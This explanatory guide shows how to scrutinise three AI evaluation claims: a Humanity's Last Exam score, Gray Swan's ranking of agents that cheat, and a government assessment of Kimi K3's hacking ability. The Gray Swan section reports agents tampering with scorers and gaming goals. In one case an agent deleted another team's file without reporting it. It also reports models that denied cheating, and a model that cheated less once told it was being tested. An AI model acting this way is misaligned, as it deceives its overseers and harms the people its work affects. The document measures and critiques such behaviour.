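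Few AI evaluators have made close to ten claims that can be scored. The arrangements inside Anthropic and OpenAI began only in October and November 2026. Many evaluators conclude that a risk is "low" without giving a probability or a date, and only a disaster would clearly prove them wrong. Companies also replace models so quickly that a prediction about one may never be properly tested. A good warning can look like a false alarm when the company fixes the problem and nothing happens.

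Evaluators could make their main conclusions easier for outsiders to check by attaching a probability and a deadline to each. METR came close when it limited its conclusion about bottlenecks at Anthropic to the next year. Readers can check that conclusion in November 2027, if Anthropic lets them see the figures.

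## Three recent claims examined from the outside

Most readers meet an evaluation claim on the day it comes out, long before anyone can score it as a forecast. They can still learn a good deal from public material by asking six questions, always in the same order:

1. **What exactly is the claim?** Write down the model, the test, the conditions and the number.
2. **What did the evaluator disclose?** Look for the settings, the grading and the number of tasks.
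3. **Who has reproduced the result?** A news story that repeats the number doesn't count.
4. **Who gains if people believe it?** Include the evaluator's customers, funders and directors.
5. **What could the evaluator see?** It may have had only the public product, or much more.
6. **What is the evaluator's record?** Look for earlier claims that others have checked.

Asking the questions in this order saves time, because a reader who learns from the first one that a headline misstates the result may not need to ask the other five.

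### Claude Fable 5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions compiled by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on it with tools. If that score covers the full set, luck would account for less than two points either way, so how the test was set up matters much more than chance.

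A model tested "with tools" can have a lot of help. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's website that shares the exam's name, summarises how Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model could search the web, open pages, run code and use up to 3 million tokens in total, condensing its working material every 50,000 tokens. It scored 64.7% with tools and 56.8% without, so the tools added about eight points.

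A model with web search could look up answers, because people discuss the exam's questions online. Anthropic blocked known pages with such discussions, had Claude Opus 4.6 read the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had looked up an answer, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. These precautions are sensible, but Opus 4.6 also graded the exam, so one Claude model was both grading and checking another. Anthropic has changed its set-up between releases on other benchmarks, so readers should look for the same details in Fable 5.2's system card before assuming that the settings carried over.

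They should also check which model answered, because Claude Opus 4.8 answered some flagged tasks in place of the earlier Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) saw this mostly on scientific questions, including some from Humanity's Last Exam. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions, so how an evaluator counts refusals could change the score by several points. The 74.2% might measure Fable 5.2 as customers get it, or the model without its safeguards.

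Artificial Analysis published the nearest independent result in June, when it recorded 53% for Fable 5. This neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's figure, because it comes from an earlier model in a different set-up. No outside group appears to have published a run of Fable 5.2 under Anthropic's conditions.

Anthropic gains directly from a high score, since it sells the model and published the number at launch. As the developer, it could see every answer and search, and try any number of settings before choosing which to report. Its record is mixed. Epoch AI once measured 55% on a science benchmark where Anthropic had reported 65%, but Simula's reviewers credited Anthropic with disclosing more about contamination than its main rivals did. The broader claim that Fable 5.2 is one of the strongest models has better support, because the model is level with GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own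 index.

**The comparison with early 2025.** In the paper that introduced the exam, Phan and colleagues (2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set. That figure and the 74.2% differ in several ways besides the model, so a journalist who compared them to show how fast AI has improved could mislead readers.

The models of early 2025 answered without tools, and tools gave Mythos Preview about as many points as the best of those models scored in total. How the exam's makers chose the questions matters even more. They tried each candidate question on leading models of the time and rejected those the models got right. If a teacher deleted every question that this year's class could answer and gave the class the rest, the marks would be very low, partly because the class is weak and partly because of how the teacher picked the questions. Next year's class would do better even if it were no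 cleverer, because it wouldn't get all the same questions wrong.

The questions have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. Some of the official answers were wrong. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated in July 2025 that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. A model that answered one of those questions correctly would have lost a mark.

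Most of the rise is probably still genuine. Mythos Preview reached 56.8% without tools, and models have improved greatly on many tests whose designers chose the questions differently. But 8% and 74.2% aren't enough to calculate how much better the models have become.

The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 68% on it in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026). Comparing this with Fable 5.2's score doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is six points better than Opus 5.5, because the tester and the questions also differed.

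The choice of questions could change the score a lot. Suppose the makers took all 1,000 questions from the original 2,500. Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the originals, missing 645. Its score on the smaller set could be anywhere from 35.5%, if all 645 were included, to 100%, if none were. The real figure is surely far from both extremes, but we can't work it out from the 74.2%. Removing questions whose official answers were wrong would tend to raise scores, while removing easy questions would lower them. The only good way to compare the two models is to run both on the same questions, with the same tools and grader.

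A careful journalist could print "Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5.2 model scored 74.2% using tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions," but not "AI has become nine times better at the world's hardest exam since early 2025."

### Gray Swan's ranking of AI agents that cheat

On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public set of safety tests. One of them ranks 20 models by how often they cheat when working as agents. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%.

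Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed the system in 62.8% of scenarios. That can't be right, because there were 25 scenarios and 62.8% of 25 is 15.7, which isn't a whole number. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the figure as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The average could be the same whether the model cheated in well over half the runs of every scenario, or in nearly every run of about two thirds of them and never in the rest.

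According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Many people would call that reckless rather than dishonest. A company that wants to know whether an agent will fake its test results therefore needs more than the overall score. It could start with the results for each environment, which Gray Swan publishes for free.

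**The number of runs** is harder to determine. Faisal writes that Gray Swan tested 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each "variant" five times. Some scenarios must have several variants, or Gray Swan must have left out some runs, because a single variant per scenario would give every model 125 runs and make every score a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would then be exactly one case of cheating, but the 4.1% scored by both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 would be impossible. A reporter should ask for the total number of runs.

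A reporter should also ask who or what decides that a run counts as cheating. The answer isn't on the tracker's front page, and it could change the ranking. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes grading more dependable, but it catches only the use of planted loopholes.

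Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent contamination, so nobody else can run the same test. Other groups have measured cheating in their own ways. UK AISI gave five earlier models 475 runs each on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. This supports the general finding that leading models cheat, but not Gray Swan's ranking of them.

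*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports early results from another cheating benchmark, on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. The two models had tied in Gray Swan's test, so the difference gives some reason for caution. peralice calls the work very tentative, but it shows how much can depend on the choice of scenarios. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most scenarios, and only two had a substantial number of cases.

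In one of these scenarios, peralice added a line to the prompt telling the model it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 also recognised some of Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, its 4.1% may be lower than its rate in ordinary work.

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it may have customers among the companies it ranks. It says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Faisal adds that the firm has a written conflict-of-interest policy. Gray Swan is also developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes its own models. The day after the launch, Gray Swan's list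 of changes included "Meta credit on Reward Hacking", but the firm did not explain on the front page what Meta had contributed.

The most important tie is through Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan who joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its Safety and Security Committee. Both news reports quote him, but neither mentions his role at OpenAI, whose models took the first four places. Nothing suggests that Kolter influenced the scores, but a reader would want to know about the connection before repeating that an independent firm ranked OpenAI first. A reporter should ask whether Kolter still holds the position and what part, if any, he played in the test.

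The other results don't seem to favour partners. Nvidia is a partner, yet its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst in Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Attackers succeeded against it 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting such attacks, although Gemini 3.8 Flash came last for cheating.

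Gray Swan says it runs its tests on each new release, so the ranking covers models on sale but not those the companies use only internally. Gray Swan has a longer record of testing attacks than of testing cheating. In spring 2025 it ran a competition in which nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, of which over 62,000 succeeded. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that UK AISI hosted the event and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported it. The public cheating test is only a few days old and has no track record yet.

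More runs wouldn't help much. Suppose Model X always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the other 24. It scores 4%, close to what Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 got, and would still score 4% after a million more runs. But if Gray Swan had written 25 different scenarios of the same general kind, Model X might have cheated in none of them, or in two, and scored 0% or 8%.

Repeating the runs measures a model's behavior in these 25 scenarios more precisely, but it can't establish whether the scenarios are typical. If *s* is the standard deviation of a model's cheating rate across scenarios, the choice of scenarios contributes a standard error of *s*/√25, or *s*/5, however many runs there are. For Model X, *s* is 20 points, so the standard error is 4 points, as large as the score. Gray Swan would need 100 scenarios to halve it. The 25 scenarios also share 11 environments, so they may provide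 less information than 25 independent ones would.

This makes close rankings nearly meaningless. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, and the next company's best model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, scored 8.0%. The gap between the top and the bottom is much more reliable. Even if Gemini 3.8 Flash's behaviour varied as much as possible between scenarios, the 95% range for similar scenarios would be roughly 44% to 82%, far above anything plausible for GPT-6.2 Astra. That still assumes scenarios like Gray Swan's, so a customer whose agents do quite different work has less reason to rely on even this gap.

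A journalist could print: "Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in about 63% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in under 1%, in 25 scenarios devised by Gray Swan. Gray Swan sells evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder joined OpenAI's board in 2024." It would be wrong to print that independent tests prove OpenAI makes the most honest AI.

### The US government's assessment of Kimi K3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) regularly evaluates Chinese models. Its parent agency's publications list, where the centre now also appears as CAISSI, has a recent item on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August 2026. The assessment from three weeks earlier of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a better case for the six questions because a second government took part.

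NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026. Its title shows that the assessment is preliminary and covers only cyber capabilities. One of its benchmarks, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can build a complete working attack from a known software flaw. A model could do badly on this test and still be good at finding flaws or writing convincing emails to steal passwords.

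Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The gap is far too large to be luck in a test of any reasonable size, and NIST's chart of the ExploitBench results includes 95% confidence intervals.

However, the American models are unnamed, so readers can't tell whether they were on sale at the time or whether the testers had switched off their safeguards. The average also doesn't show how much the models' scores varied. Two models that scored 62% and 90% would average 76%, and so would two that both scored 76%. Someone deciding how to defend a network needs to know whether Kimi K3 was close to any American model that criminals could already use.

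A 44-point gap also doesn't show how many months behind Moonshot was. Scores on a new benchmark can rise quickly, as they did within months on SWE-Bench Pro.

UK AISI's participation makes the finding more credible, because two teams of specialists endorsed it. But the two institutes shared a single assessment, so if its set-up handicapped Kimi K3, for example with a scaffold that suited American models better, both would have published the same mistake. To reproduce the finding, a separate team would need to choose its own set-up, and no such study appears to have been published. That team couldn't repeat the American half of the comparison anyway, because the American models weren't named.

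The US government wants American companies to lead in AI, and its officials have used CAISI's work to argue that they do. When CAISI reported on several DeepSeek models in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, attacked the report in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) as politics presented as science, and objected that it contained no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors in the models. His criticism is aimed more at the report's security claims and tone than at its capability scores.

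A large American lead makes existing policy look successful, but officials can also gain from a small one. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described Chinese open-weight models as close to the frontier in performance and already widely used by American businesses. It recommended building an American alternative, which looks more urgent if the gap is small. A sceptical reader therefore can't assume that CAISI has exaggerated the American lead. The committee also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. This could be true, but no benchmark result could disprove it, so readers should ask for specific examples.

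Britain's institute has less reason to care whether America leads, but it depends on American companies and agencies for early access to models. It lost that access for 17 days in September.

**CAISI's access** probably varies with the model. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, CAISI can run the model on its own computers, remove its safeguards and inspect its internal workings without permission. Anyone else with enough computing power can do the same, so CAISI's findings about such models are unusually easy to check. CAISI normally needs the developer's agreement to access an American model before release.

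CAISI's record offers some reassurance that it isn't just trying to play down Chinese progress, because its findings haven't all flattered American companies. In April 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published two weeks before the Kimi K3 results, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June. CAISI put its general abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and its cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

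These figures also make the Kimi K3 headline less comforting. If one Chinese model was about four months behind a leading American one at hacking, readers can't conclude much about Chinese AI as a whole from another model's weak result.

A fair summary would be that, in a preliminary assessment, American and British government testers scored China's Kimi K3 at 32% for hacking ability, against an average of 76% for leading US models they did not name. Saying that China's AI is too far behind to threaten Western networks would be unfair.

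### The three cases side by side

The times below are rough estimates for a reader who starts from a news story and reads the evaluator's summary, charts and policies, but not every appendix.

| | Fable 5.2's exam score | Gray Swan's cheating ranking | Assessment of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 74.2% with tools | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, over 25 scenarios | 32.2%, against a US average of 76.2% |
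| Main detail to look for | Which tools, and which model answered flagged questions | Total runs, and who judged the cheating | Names and settings of the US models |
| Reproduced? | Apparently not | No; the test items are private | Apparently not; two governments ran one joint assessment |
| Who gains | Anthropic, which sells the model | Gray Swan, which sells evaluations and has a tie to OpenAI | US officials, whichever way the result goes |
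| What the evaluator could see | Everything | Models on sale | More for open-weight models than for others |
| Record | Mixed | Long for attacks, new for cheating | Several evaluations, some unflattering to US companies |
| Safest use | A sign that the model is strong | Telling the top of the table from the bottom | A dated finding about one model's hacking ability |
| Estimated time | 20 minutes | 45 minutes | 30 minutes |
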